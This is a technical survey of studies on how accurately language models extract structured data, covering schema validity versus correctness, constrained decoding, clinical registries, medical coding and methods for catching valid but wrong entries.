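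The seventh metric, faithfulness, gives partial credit for shared words. It is more lenient than exact match but not always fairer. "United States" shares no words with "American", so it still scores zero. The invented "American country music artist" shares three words with the correct "country music artist" and scores 0.86.

GPT-5.4's results, in per cent, depend heavily on the source:

| Source | Valid | Values matched | Records entirely right |
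|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.6 |
| Documents | 92.0 | 54.6 | 10.1 |
| Meetings | 86.9 | 18.0 | 0.9 or less |
| Overall | 99.3 | 79.8 | 46.9 |

The overall figures give more weight to complex schemas, and the Wikipedia passages account for about 93 per cent of the weight. The overall share of perfect records leaves out the meetings.

Because invalid outputs score zero, the gap between validity and value accuracy measures the mismatches that a schema check would miss. On the Wikipedia passages, the gap is 17.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.5 points for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest model in the test (85.8 per cent valid, 69.3 per cent matched). The two models therefore produce about the same number of undetected mismatches. gpt-oss-20b scores lower mainly because 14 per cent of its outputs are invalid, which a registry would detect.

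Some of these mismatches are not real errors. A model got no credit for writing "First of December" instead of "December 1st", and a model that lists two directors in the opposite order from the reference is marked wrong on both names. Some schemas also require a written explanation, which a model is unlikely to word exactly as the reference does. Other mismatches are real errors, such as when a model wrote "25 to 35" for a product's target age that the meeting transcript gave as "15 to 35 years". Singh and colleagues give examples of both kinds, but not the share of each.

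The team also switched off extended reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, and used the lowest setting for GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They argue that the task is closer to lookup than problem-solving because the answers are already in the source. But many questions require combining facts from two passages, so some models might do better with reasoning on.

The main test stated the schema only in the prompt. On the meetings, the team also tried enforcing it for three models. The last column below divides the values matched by the share of valid outputs. All figures are in per cent, without and then with enforcement:

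| Model | Valid | Values matched | Values matched among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 95.6 | 23.7 → 27.0 | 27.6 → 28.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3 → 86.9 | 19.0 → 21.2 | 24.6 → 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 → 80.8 | 18.0 → 17.3 | 20.7 → 21.4 |

Value accuracy rose or fell with the number of valid outputs, while accuracy among valid outputs hardly changed.

Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, which makes Interfaze, the model that ranked sixth in their table. An online version of the table, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, had grown to 29 models by July 2026. It lists Interfaze's value accuracy as 80.5 per cent, up from 79.5 in the paper. Interfaze is the only one of the original 21 models whose scores changed.

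### Errors that masking repairs and errors it leaves

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (September 2026), Chavan gave 14 tasks to five models with 0.6B to 4B parameters. Without masking, each model produced valid output on between 11 and 14 of the tasks (78.6 to 100 per cent). With masking, every output was valid, a gain of eight valid outputs across the five models.

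Some of these were prices from a receipt. Two models wrote them as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The mask blocked the quotation mark and the dollar sign, and the models then wrote the right numbers, though a line of code could have made the same repair.

Masking didn't help when a model left out part of the task. One prompt asked for two actions, a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B requested only the search, with or without a mask. The mask allowed this because the schema required only at least one action. A schema that required two would have forced the model to add a second action, but not necessarily the right email.

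Llama 3.2 1B requested both actions under one of the masks, but the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that the model had chosen the right functions and filled in the required parameters.

This generous scoring also affects Chavan's averages. With the XGrammar mask, the five models scored between 94.3 and 100 per cent for content. But eight of the 14 tasks had no expected values, and these appear to count as full marks in the averages. Qwen3 0.6B's 94.3 per cent matches 13 perfect scores and a 0.2 on the missing email. Those scores would average 86.7 per cent over the six tasks with expected values.

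A larger study found more wrong values when software enforced the schema. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, gave 22 open models and GPT-4o 995 emails, such as IT support requests and sick-leave notes. GPT-4o had written the emails from known data, and the team checked them by hand. In two of the test's five settings, the prompt contained the schema and an example, and only the enforcement differed. These are the totals across models:

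| | Prompt-only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Records entirely right | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing values or fields | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |

Enforcement removed nearly all the failures but produced no more correct records. Many of the additional wrong values probably come from outputs that would otherwise have failed, but not all do. DeepSeek-R1 14B had only one failed output without enforcement, yet its correct records fell from 433 to 364 when the schema was enforced. GPT-4o's records with at least one error rose from 473 to 555.

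Part of this may be because the mask kept models from reasoning before writing the record. Tenckhoff and colleagues extracted records from any surrounding text, so a model without a mask could reason first and still get credit. The counts also include differences in wording, because the support requests have a free-text field for describing the problem.

### Missing rows and very large schemas

A valid record can also be incomplete. A schema for a list usually accepts any number of entries, so a list that stops after 50 of 1,000 rows passes the check.

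LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* (July 2026) tested how accurately models extract data from 370 business documents. Using its provider's structured-output feature, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9 per cent on documents of up to ten pages, 27.9 per cent on those over 50 pages, and 1.5 per cent on tables of more than 1,000 rows. On long documents, models lost points mostly by leaving out whole rows rather than misreading them. Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent that could go through a document in several steps, scored 88.1 per cent on the long documents. LlamaIndex sells extraction software, and its own product ranked first.

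Ferguson and colleagues, whose separate benchmark is also called *ExtractBench* (February 2026), found that models can fail to produce a valid record at all when the schema is very large. They tested six models on 35 PDF documents. Only 107 of the 210 outputs were valid, and 4.6 per cent of fields passed. The low pass rate is mostly due to one schema for financial filings, which has 369 fields and makes up 84 per cent of all the fields scored. No model produced a valid record for it. Without that schema, 28.0 per cent of fields passed.

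Among valid outputs, which came mostly from easier documents, 72.9 per cent of fields passed. A document type's validity rate was a poor guide to its accuracy. For sports results, 90 per cent of outputs were valid but only 12.5 per cent of fields passed, partly because the scoring treated a long list of athletes as one field. When the team switched on the providers' structured-output features, overall validity fell from 51 to 37 per cent. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, although prompts alone had produced valid output for it 62 per cent of the time.

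### Field accuracy and record accuracy

Most benchmarks report the share of fields that are right. Someone who uses several fields together, for example to select patients by tumour type, stage and date of diagnosis, needs all of them to be right in the same record. If a record has $k$ fields, and each is independently right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{share of records entirely right} = p^k.$$

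If a record has 30 fields, each with 98 per cent accuracy, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole record is correct is 0.98^30, or 54.5 per cent. To get 95 per cent of such records entirely right, each field would need an accuracy of about 99.8 per cent.

In practice errors are rarely independent. A faded scan can make a model misread many fields at once, while a badly worded label can spoil the same field in every record. The table shows four ways in which a registry with 30 fields per record could reach an average field accuracy of exactly 98 per cent:

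| Pattern of errors | Records entirely right |
|---|---|
| One field is right 40% of the time, the other 29 always | 40% |
| Every field is independently right 98% of the time | 54.5% |
| Fields are right 89% of the time in a tenth of the reports, and 99% in the rest | 66.9% |
| Every field is wrong in 2% of the reports | 98% |

The first and last rows give the lowest and highest possible shares of perfect records, which are $1 - k(1-p)$, here 40 per cent, and $p$. The first row also shows why a registry should measure each field separately. If the bad field were tumour behaviour, the registry's cancer counts would be useless even though the average accuracy would still be 98 per cent.

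Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, give examples of how one mistake can spread. Their 100 artificial documents contain rules that change how a reader should interpret the values:

- An investment report includes later corrections, one of which replaces the whole earlier table. A model that overlooks this gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong.
- A hotel statement reclassifies company bookings for 11 or more guests. Missing that rule spoils 27 of 168 fields.
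- A broadcaster's report caps the points that each programme can contribute. Ignoring the cap for a single programme makes 21 of 35 totals wrong.

Their results also show how much errors cluster in particular documents. On the 25 documents with charts and maps, which have 54 values each on average, GPT-6 Astra scored 94.7 per cent for values. If errors were independent and every document had 54 values, about 5 per cent of the documents would be perfect, but 64 per cent were. Even when errors cluster, few records may be perfect. A commercial tool called Extend scored 99.6 per cent on the documents with special rules but got only 6 of 22 entirely right. Those documents average about 5,500 values, so even a few errors per thousand can leave most of them with at least one error.

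Field and whole-record scores also differ widely for shorter records. On the emails in *LLMStructBench*, GPT-4o scored 0.96 for fields but only 0.52 for whole records, although the emails averaged fewer than ten values each. The field score is higher than exact matching would give because it includes credit for correct field names and near misses. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) report in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* that their company's system got 90.4 per cent of objects (groups of fields about one thing) and 62.7 per cent of whole outputs right.

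### Whether the gap narrows in newer models

The best evidence is the Structured Output Benchmark, because it tested successive models on the same records. The figures are in per cent, and the gap is in percentage points:

| Model | Valid | Values matched | Gap | Records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9 | 78.3 | 18.6 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 76.9 | 21.4 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3 | 79.8 | 19.5 | 46.9 |
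| GPT-5.5 | 97.8 | 79.5 | 18.3 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9 | 77.9 | 20.0 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.4 | 79.3 | 19.1 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 77.9 | 19.8 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.3 | 78.7 | 20.6 | 42.4 |

There is no clear trend across model generations. Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* calls the gains from one generation to the next "flat". The gap between valid and correct output is also a poor measure of progress, because it can shrink when a model produces more invalid output. GPT-5.5 has a smaller gap than GPT-5.4 but matched slightly fewer values.

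Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest gap of the 29 models, at 14.6 points, and the highest value accuracy, at 82.0 per cent. It is also one of the models whose reasoning Interfaze couldn't switch off, which may have helped.

Models may still be improving at extraction even though the scores are flat. If many of the remaining mismatches are differences in wording or mistakes in the reference answers, a better model can't score much higher. The test also leaves out most of the benefit of reasoning, where many newer models have improved.

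Newer models have done well on much harder documents. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran ten coding agents on *ExtractBench Pro*, with up to three hours per document:

| Model | Value score | Documents entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.8% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.8% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 60.2% | 12% |

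These scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary records because the team, which also works for LlamaIndex, made the documents harder until few or none of its trial systems could extract them perfectly. Many systems already scored above 95 per cent on older benchmarks. Each agent processed each document once. Failed runs and wrong values both count as zero, so the scores don't separately measure the gap between validity and correctness.

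This test has no results for older models, and by July none of the models in the last table had appeared on the Structured Output Benchmark leaderboard. Finding out whether the gap has narrowed would require running old and new models on the same ordinary documents, with reasoning switched on. Most of the fields would need to be enums, so that differences in wording don't count as errors.

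## Accuracy in clinical registries and coded records

Several studies from 2026 tested models on hospital records, which are longer and messier than most benchmark documents, and compared the models' answers with entries made by trained staff. Accuracy varied widely between fields of the record. One system matched 99.5 per cent of the entries for a patient's sex, while the best models in a cancer registry study gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55 per cent of the time.

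### Eight variables from a cancer registry

In the United States, specialists called registrars read each cancer patient's records and enter the details in a standard format. This can take hours per patient. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could fill in eight of the standard variables for 5,939 patients of a North Carolina hospital system. The patients had cancer of the liver, lung, breast, prostate, colon, ovary or uterus. The researchers used the registrars' entries as the reference answers.

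The patients had a median of 202 reports each, so the team kept only the five most relevant types, written between 60 days before diagnosis and 365 days after it. That left a median of 39 reports and about 36,000 tokens per patient. The prompt contained each variable's description, allowed values and official coding instructions. The team repaired a few common slips, such as separators in dates, and counted every other invalid value as wrong. The table shows approximate results for the best models:

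| Variable | Allowed values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the body | 7 | F1 around 0.8 |
| Grade (how abnormal the cells look) | 9 | F1 around 0.8 |
| Summary stage (how far the cancer has spread) | 9 | F1 around 0.8 |
| Primary site | 36 | F1 around 0.77 |
| Number of nearby lymph nodes examined | 96 | F1 around 0.77 |
| Number of those nodes with cancer | 95 | F1 around 0.77 |
| Date of diagnosis | any date | 55% exact, 85% within 30 days |
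| Date of first treatment | any date | 55% exact, 85% within 30 days |

The 0.77 figure is an average over the three variables with long lists of values. A long list made the task only slightly harder, probably because the pathologist has already written down the lymph-node count.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results overall but cost about 45 times as much to run as the open model gpt-oss-120b, which came within 2 per cent of it on the three variables with short lists. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored about 20 per cent lower on the side of the body, but did better than gpt-oss-120b on primary site and nodes examined. Gemma 12B and Llama 3.1 8B did much worse on most variables.

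The two smallest models also gave the most invalid answers, mostly variations on the wording of a code's definition. The other three usually failed by giving no value, often explaining that the records didn't contain enough information. When they couldn't establish an exact date, they typically gave the month or the year. These answers counted as wrong, although a registrar could use them. A mask that required eight digits would have made the model invent a day, and the entry would have passed every check.

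Fuchs and colleagues suggest that dates are hard because they often appear in a report's metadata instead of its text. An error of up to 30 days may not matter to someone looking for patients who might join a trial, since they need only the rough period. But a researcher studying the wait between diagnosis and treatment subtracts one date from the other, so if each can be 30 days off in either direction, the wait can be off by up to 60 days.

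The test was easier than a registrar's job in one respect, because the team used the registry's own date of diagnosis to choose which reports the models saw. A registry using a model to find that date wouldn't have it yet. The study also included only patients diagnosed and first treated within the same hospital system, so their records were unusually complete. But the models date from 2025 and the team didn't tune the prompts to each variable, so a registry could probably do better now.

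### Valid JSON in clinical studies

Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, used Llama 2 to look for five features, such as liver cirrhosis and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), in the histories of 500 hospital patients. When they asked for JSON in the prompt, the model left out brackets and wrote characters that broke the parser. They switched to masking with a grammar, which also made the model quote an excerpt from the history before it answered true or false. Every answer then had the right form, but the smallest version of Llama 2 still reported ascites when the history described a healthy woman with a kidney mass.

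Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, had no such trouble with format. Their system runs an open 32B model on a hospital's own servers, and it can mask output and retry up to three times. On 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports it produced no invalid JSON. These are its rates of exact agreement with a database that clinical experts had filled in by hand:

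| Field | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Sex | 99.5% |
| Year of surgery | 98.1% |
| Organ | 95.8% |
| T stage (extent of the main tumour) | 95.6% |
| N stage (spread to lymph nodes) | 92.4% |
| Tissue type | 87.5% |
| Tumour size | 78.1% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 changed none of these rates by more than about two points, so random variation explains few of the errors. Tumour size was hardest because a report can list several measurements, and the model and the expert sometimes chose different ones, such as the size of the whole lesion and the size of its invasive part. About 88 per cent of the model's sizes were within 10 millimetres of the expert's.

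Masking still doesn't guarantee readable output in practice. In *LEAF*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) had three open models read 3,253 records of respiratory patients treated with traditional Chinese medicine and label each of 35 symptoms "present", "absent" or "not mentioned". The software was supposed to enforce the schema, but the share of outputs that were valid JSON ranged from 96 to 100 per cent, depending on the model. In an early trial, Phi-4 put Markdown code-block markers around some of its answers. A mask built from the schema would have blocked those markers, so the schema can't have been fully enforced.

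BianCang, a model specialised in Chinese medicine, produced no usable output for 26 of the 651 records in the final test, compared with one for Qwen2.5 14B and none for Phi-4. Luo and colleagues excluded those records when they scored each model, which could have inflated BianCang's score, but it still ranked last.

The clinicians had no time to label the symptoms by hand, so the team trained a simple classifier to predict each patient's diagnosis from the extracted symptoms. They then ranked the extraction models by how well the classifier predicted the diagnoses. This measures the data's usefulness for prediction rather than their accuracy. If a model always recorded wheezing as breathlessness, the classifier could learn from the mislabelled symptom and score just as well. Before training, the team also merged "absent" with "not mentioned", so the data no longer showed which symptoms a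 doctor had ruled out.

### Three kinds of wrong code

Hospitals also record diagnoses as codes, which insurers use for payment and health agencies use for statistics. The American system, ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000 codes for diseases and injuries. Suppose that a patient has acute appendicitis with inflammation of the nearby abdominal lining but no perforation. The right code is K35.30, and a model could get it wrong in three ways:

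| Error | Example | Does a mask block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The code doesn't exist | K35.77 | yes |
| The code exists but is wrong | K52.9, unspecified colitis | no |
| The code is right but too general | K35.80, unspecified acute appendicitis | no |

If the developer leaves headings off the list, a mask can also block the heading K35, which covers all acute appendicitis. But K35.80 has to stay on the list, because it is the right code when the notes give no further detail.

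The best-known measurement of these errors is now old. In December 2023, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave models the official descriptions of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and asked for the matching code. This is easier than coding a patient's notes, since the description already states the diagnosis, but the models had to answer from memory. GPT-4, the best of them, gave the exact code 33.9 per cent of the time. Its wrong answers break down as follows:

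- 18.5 per cent didn't exist.
- 12.7 per cent existed but were too vague for hospitals to use in billing.
- 68.8 per cent were real, billable codes.

Even a mask that allowed only billable codes would therefore have blocked fewer than a third of GPT-4's wrong codes, and the model would then have had to output another code in place of each one. In the smaller American system of procedure codes, only 6.1 per cent of the wrong answers were codes that didn't exist.

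Performance was much better on codes that hospitals use often. In a sample of 200 codes weighted by how often one hospital system used them, GPT-4 got 75.5 per cent exactly right. Two physicians read its 46 wrong answers in that sample and judged that five meant the same as the right code and six were correct but too general.

Newer models still invent codes when they have to rely on memory. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* tested models on patient images and found that 57.3 per cent of GPT-4o's 117 terms for physical features had the wrong identifier, and 34.2 per cent didn't exist in the official vocabulary. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 coded operations on brain tumours and produced nonexistent codes about as often as it misused real ones.

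Training also improves accuracy. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that training Llama 3 70B on artificial patient notes raised its F1 for exact ICD-10-CM codes from 0.180 to 0.704. The trained model's F1 for the broad category alone was 0.864, so many of its remaining errors had the right category but the wrong exact code. The test notes were also artificial, and real notes may be harder to code.

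### Coding with a lookup tool

ICD-10-CM is far too long for an enum, so developers usually let the model search the official list. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models received search results along with each request for a primary-care code. Most invented almost no codes, and 28 reached an F1 above 0.8. But the models rarely declined to choose, and some picked a code even for unintelligible text.

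Showing a model the list can also lead it to report things that aren't in the text. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* describes a Llama model that did much better once the prompt contained the relevant codes and their definitions, but also began to over-interpret the notes. For example, it recorded "cough" for a patient with "congested respirations".

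Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, tested lookup on real discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. Their software works like this:

1. The model searches the official index for a condition and browses the codes beneath it.
2. It opens the full entry for a candidate code, with the rules for its use.
3. It consults the official coding guidelines if necessary.
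4. It submits its final list, and the software rejects any code that no search has returned.

Like a mask, the last step blocks any invented code. The next table gives the F1 scores of this set-up and three others, measured against the hospital's own codes. A code is "rare" if it occurs at most 100 times in a large set of training records, and "common" if it occurs more than 1,000 times.

| System | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes |
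|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, from memory | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with lookup | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a fixed sequence of steps | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on the same hospital's records | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |

Lookup roughly doubled the score on rare codes but made less difference on common ones, where the model already did better without it. For another model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, lookup lowered the score on common codes from 0.566 to 0.546.

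The fixed sequence comes from *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025), which presents the first system to cover all of ICD-10. The system did best on rare codes but scored close to zero on injuries. The guidelines require companion codes for an injury's cause and the place where it happened, and a system that can't go back and search again tends to miss them. With free use of the lookup tools, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.276 and 0.363 on these codes. Most of the codes that models missed had never come up in their searches. A validity check can't detect missing codes, just as it can't detect missing table rows.

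Even with lookup, 56 per cent of the codes that Claude Opus 4.6 submitted matched the hospital's, compared with 36 to 50 per cent for the other five models. All the codes that did not match were real codes. Yock and colleagues also found that the models had opened the official entry for 74 to 95 per cent of their wrong codes before submitting them. In those cases, the models had the code's definition but misjudged whether it applied to the patient.

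### Disagreement among human experts

Some of those mismatches may not be errors. One patient in the same study had possible colitis or appendicitis and a history of sleep apnoea. The model coded all three conditions, but the hospital's coders had left out the sleep apnoea, presumably because nobody treated it during the stay, so the extra code counted against the model. Yock and colleagues consider the model's choice defensible under the coding rules. The hospital's codes also include conditions that the discharge summary never mentions, so no model could find them by reading it.

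Hand-made databases have gaps as well. In the one that Posta and colleagues used, 1,136 of the 2,073 records had no T stage, and their system proposed a value for 713 of those. The experts probably overlooked some of these stages, and the system may have invented others. The team didn't check the proposed values against the reports, and left them out of the accuracy figures. Other answers were marked wrong because they were more precise than the expert's, such as "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" where the database had "adenocarcinoma".

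Measuring how accurate people are requires several of them to read the same documents. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, did this with 100 clinic notes about interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. Three specialists separately answered ten yes/no questions about each note, such as whether the patient had been in hospital with breathing problems, and then agreed on reference answers. On average, their separate answers matched the reference answers 96.2 per cent of the time. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

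Of the 12 models, gpt-oss-120b scored highest, at 97.5 per cent, and seven were statistically indistinguishable from the specialists. The comparison may favour the specialists, because they helped write the answers they were scored against. But the models benefited from prompts that the team had rewritten until GPT-4o answered each one perfectly on ten other notes. Simple versions of the questions had worked badly.

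Both people and models struggled to judge whether the patient's breathing symptoms had got worse. Doctors often copy text from earlier notes, so a note might report more coughing in one paragraph and call the patient "clinically stable" in another. Most models were between 80 and 90 per cent accurate on this question, but almost perfect on whether the patient had sarcoidosis, which a biopsy usually settles.

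The team also asked two models to choose among seven types of lung disease. Accuracy fell from 97.5 to 91.1 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 97.0 to 88.0 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The team hadn't refined this prompt in the same way, so the longer list may not be the only reason for the drop. Without a mask, the models also wrote "HP" for "hypersensitivity pneumonitis", or gave several diagnoses in order of likelihood. Chen and colleagues counted any answer that contained "unclassifiable" as that label, and otherwise took the first diagnosis. A mask would have forced the models to give one label, which would have removed the uncertainty shown by a ranked list.

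Errors in the reference put a ceiling on measured accuracy. Suppose that a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability $a$, that the reference is right with probability $r$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = ar + (1-a)(1-r).$$

If a registry used one typical specialist from this study as its reference, $r$ would be 0.962, and gpt-oss-120b, with $a = 0.975$, would score 93.9 per cent. Its apparent error rate would be 6.1 per cent, when its real error rate was 2.5 per cent. The cancer registry results have the same uncertainty because no second registrar coded the same patients. We don't know how close to 100 per cent a careful person would have come, particularly on dates.

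### Counts of rare conditions

In the earlier example of 1,000 tumours, errors inflated the count of malignant ones by 40 per cent. With a rarer condition, even a more accurate model can almost double the count. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 patients have the condition. The model finds 95 per cent of the true cases (its *sensitivity*) and correctly answers "no" for 98 per cent of the other patients (its *specificity*). It finds 190 of the 200 true cases, but it also answers "yes" for 196 of the 9,800 patients without the condition. The registry therefore shows 386 cases, more than half of them wrong, although every entry is valid.

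The problem grows as the condition becomes rarer. With the same model and 10,000 patients:

| True cases | Found | False cases | Registry total | Share of entries that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 160 | 2,060 | 92% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 386 | 49% |
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 219 | 9% |

Wiest and colleagues measured this effect. Of their 500 patients, 20 had ascites. The largest Llama 2 model had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95 per cent, so it found 19 of the 20 cases but wrongly flagged about 24 other patients, and only 44 per cent of its positive answers were right. Its overall accuracy was 95 per cent, slightly below the 96 per cent that a program would get by always answering "no". Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the specificity to 99 per cent, which cut the false positives to about five.

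False cases also make trends look smaller. If the number of true cases in the first example doubled from 200 to 400, the registry total would rise from 386 to 572, an increase of only 48 per cent.

A statistician who knows the model's error rates can correct the total. If $q$ is the share of patients that the registry shows as cases, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

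In the example, this gives (0.0386 − 0.02)/0.93, or 2 per cent, which is right. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the statistician believed it was 97.5 per cent instead of 98, the corrected total would be 147 cases, and at 98.5 per cent it would be 252. To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, someone would have to check about 3,000 records of patients without the condition. The correction applies only to the total, so a doctor can't use it to find out which of the 386 patients are really ill.

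A total can also be roughly right even when most of its entries are wrong, because missed cases and false ones offset each other. The discharge summaries that Yock and colleagues used contained 233 rare codes. With lookup, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted about 293, or 26 per cent too many. Only about 93 of them matched the hospital's codes, so it missed about 140 and wrongly added about 200.

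## Checks that find valid but wrong entries

A validator would pass all 200 of those wrongly added codes because each is a real code. To find them, software or a person must compare each entry with something outside the schema, such as another field, the source text or a second model's answer.

### Rules across fields

A *cross-field rule* compares the values in a record and flags combinations that can't all be true. Suppose doctors diagnosed a patient's cancer on 3 March and began treatment on 20 March. A rule that treatment can't precede diagnosis flags the record if the model enters the diagnosis date as 3 April, but not if it enters 3 February. The rule catches only errors that create a contradiction, and it doesn't show which date is wrong. Sending the error message back to the model is therefore risky, because the model can satisfy the rule by changing either date.

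Cancer databases already apply such rules to data from hospitals. *The ICGC ARGO data dictionary for standardizing global cancer clinical data* describes software that returns an error if a tumour's stage doesn't belong to the staging system named in the record. The software also blocks entries for treatment dated after the patient's death.

Other rules have legitimate exceptions. *Design and evaluation of an automated pediatric acute lymphoblastic leukemia registry* gives the example of leucovorin, a drug that accompanies the cancer drug methotrexate. The registry flags patients with a leucovorin prescription but no methotrexate within seven days. The team left these flags unresolved because how to interpret them depends on the patient's situation. After the team corrected the other problems, the error rate at both participating institutions was 0.001 per cent. This rate includes only broken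 rules, so it excludes wrong values that don't break a rule.

Small errors can matter more in combination than alone. For example, dates that are only a few days off can put events in the wrong order, even if each date field scores well by itself.

A registry can catch some consistent but wrong values by comparing them with data recorded by somebody else. *Validation of a nationwide clinical quality registry* did this for ten variables in a Dutch audit of upper gastrointestinal cancer, using the codes hospitals enter to log their activities. The software flagged a surgery date if the two sources differed by more than one day, and a discharge date if they differed by more than seven. A mismatch can also mean that the hospital's code is wrong, and the method can't check anything that hospitals don't log.

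### Supporting passages from the source

A developer can also make the model quote the passage that supports each value. In a JSON record, the quotation goes in a text field, and a line of code searches the source for the same words. This catches quotations that the model invented. It doesn't catch real passages that the model misread, as when it quotes "no evidence of malignancy" to support "malignant". It also can't confirm the value "not_stated", because no single passage shows that the information is missing from the rest of the document.

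Anthropic's *Citations* describes a built-in version for Claude models, which attaches the exact passage and its location to each part of an answer. The feature can't be combined with Anthropic's JSON output format. Citations have to appear between pieces of text, which a strict schema doesn't permit, so Anthropic's API returns an error if a developer switches on both. The documentation gives this way round the problem:

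1. The prompt asks for one line per field in the form "field: value", with a citation for each line and nothing but the value after the colon.
2. The developer's code assembles the response into lines, splits each one at the first colon and attaches its citations.
3. The code skips any line that has no colon or an unknown field name.
4. The code checks that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the API guarantees neither.

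The prompt shouldn't ask for "only JSON", because the response may then contain few or no citations even though the request succeeds. This method also doesn't use token masking, so a model can again write "Benign." or "see comment". The code should therefore check each value against the label set.

A link to the source makes an error easier for a reviewer to spot but doesn't prevent it. *SIFTING* (Hess, van Veenendaal and Wakkie, 2026) extracted the T stage of lung tumours from 130 radiology reports and linked findings to the source text. The stage was right for 90 per cent of the reports and wrong for about 13.

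Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction*, tested automatic source checks on 919,783 notes about US veterans. Llama 3.1 8B searched the notes for diagnoses of addiction to 11 kinds of substance and returned 622,551 pieces of text. Two filters then removed 14.59 per cent of them:

- A list of phrases removed 81,368. It discarded text that contained words such as "history", "denies" or "rule out", or that had no word suggesting a diagnosis.
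- A similarity check removed another 9,457. A small model converted the extracted text and every stretch of the note of the same length into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If no stretch was similar enough, the software discarded the extraction.

The similarity check caught some blatant inventions, such as the text Llama returned for every kind of substance when notes said little more than "consult completed". But it can't distinguish a current diagnosis from an old one or from a form's standard wording, because all of these appear in the note. The phrase list catches some of these cases, but it would also discard a true diagnosis if the extracted text included "years" or "treat". The 14.59 per cent is therefore the share that the filters removed, not a measured error rate.

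### Agreement between models

A second model can read the same document, and the registry can have a person review every entry on which the two models disagree. This check misses an error when both models make the same mistake.

Suppose that two models each choose between "benign" and "malignant" with 95 per cent accuracy, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.95², or 90.25 per cent of records, and both are wrong on 0.05², or 0.25 per cent. With only two labels, two wrong answers always match, so the models agree on 90.5 per cent of records and are wrong on 0.25/90.5, or 0.28 per cent, of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and the comparison finds nothing. The table shows these two cases and one in between, for 10,000 records:

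| Errors that the models share | Sent to a person | Undetected errors | Error rate where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 950 | 25 | 0.28% |
| Half of them | 500 | 250 | 2.6% |
| All of them | 0 | 500 | 5% |

When two models rarely disagree, they may both be accurate or may both be misreading the same documents. Models are likely to share errors when a label has a misleading name, when the prompt defines it badly or when the source is wrong.

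In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) used three models to extract 18 variables from each of 30 clinic reports about multiple sclerosis. The models, all now old, were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini. The software accepted a value if at least two models gave it, and only 3 of the 540 values had no majority. The accepted values differed from the reference 36 times (6.7 per cent), compared with 52 times for o3-mini, the best single model.

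The models made many of the same errors. If they had erred independently at the rates in the study, at least two models would have been wrong on only about 17 values, but the vote accepted 36 that differed from the reference. For the patient's current drug, each model and the vote differed from the reference twice. For the date of the latest brain scan, each model differed three or four times, but the vote differed only once.

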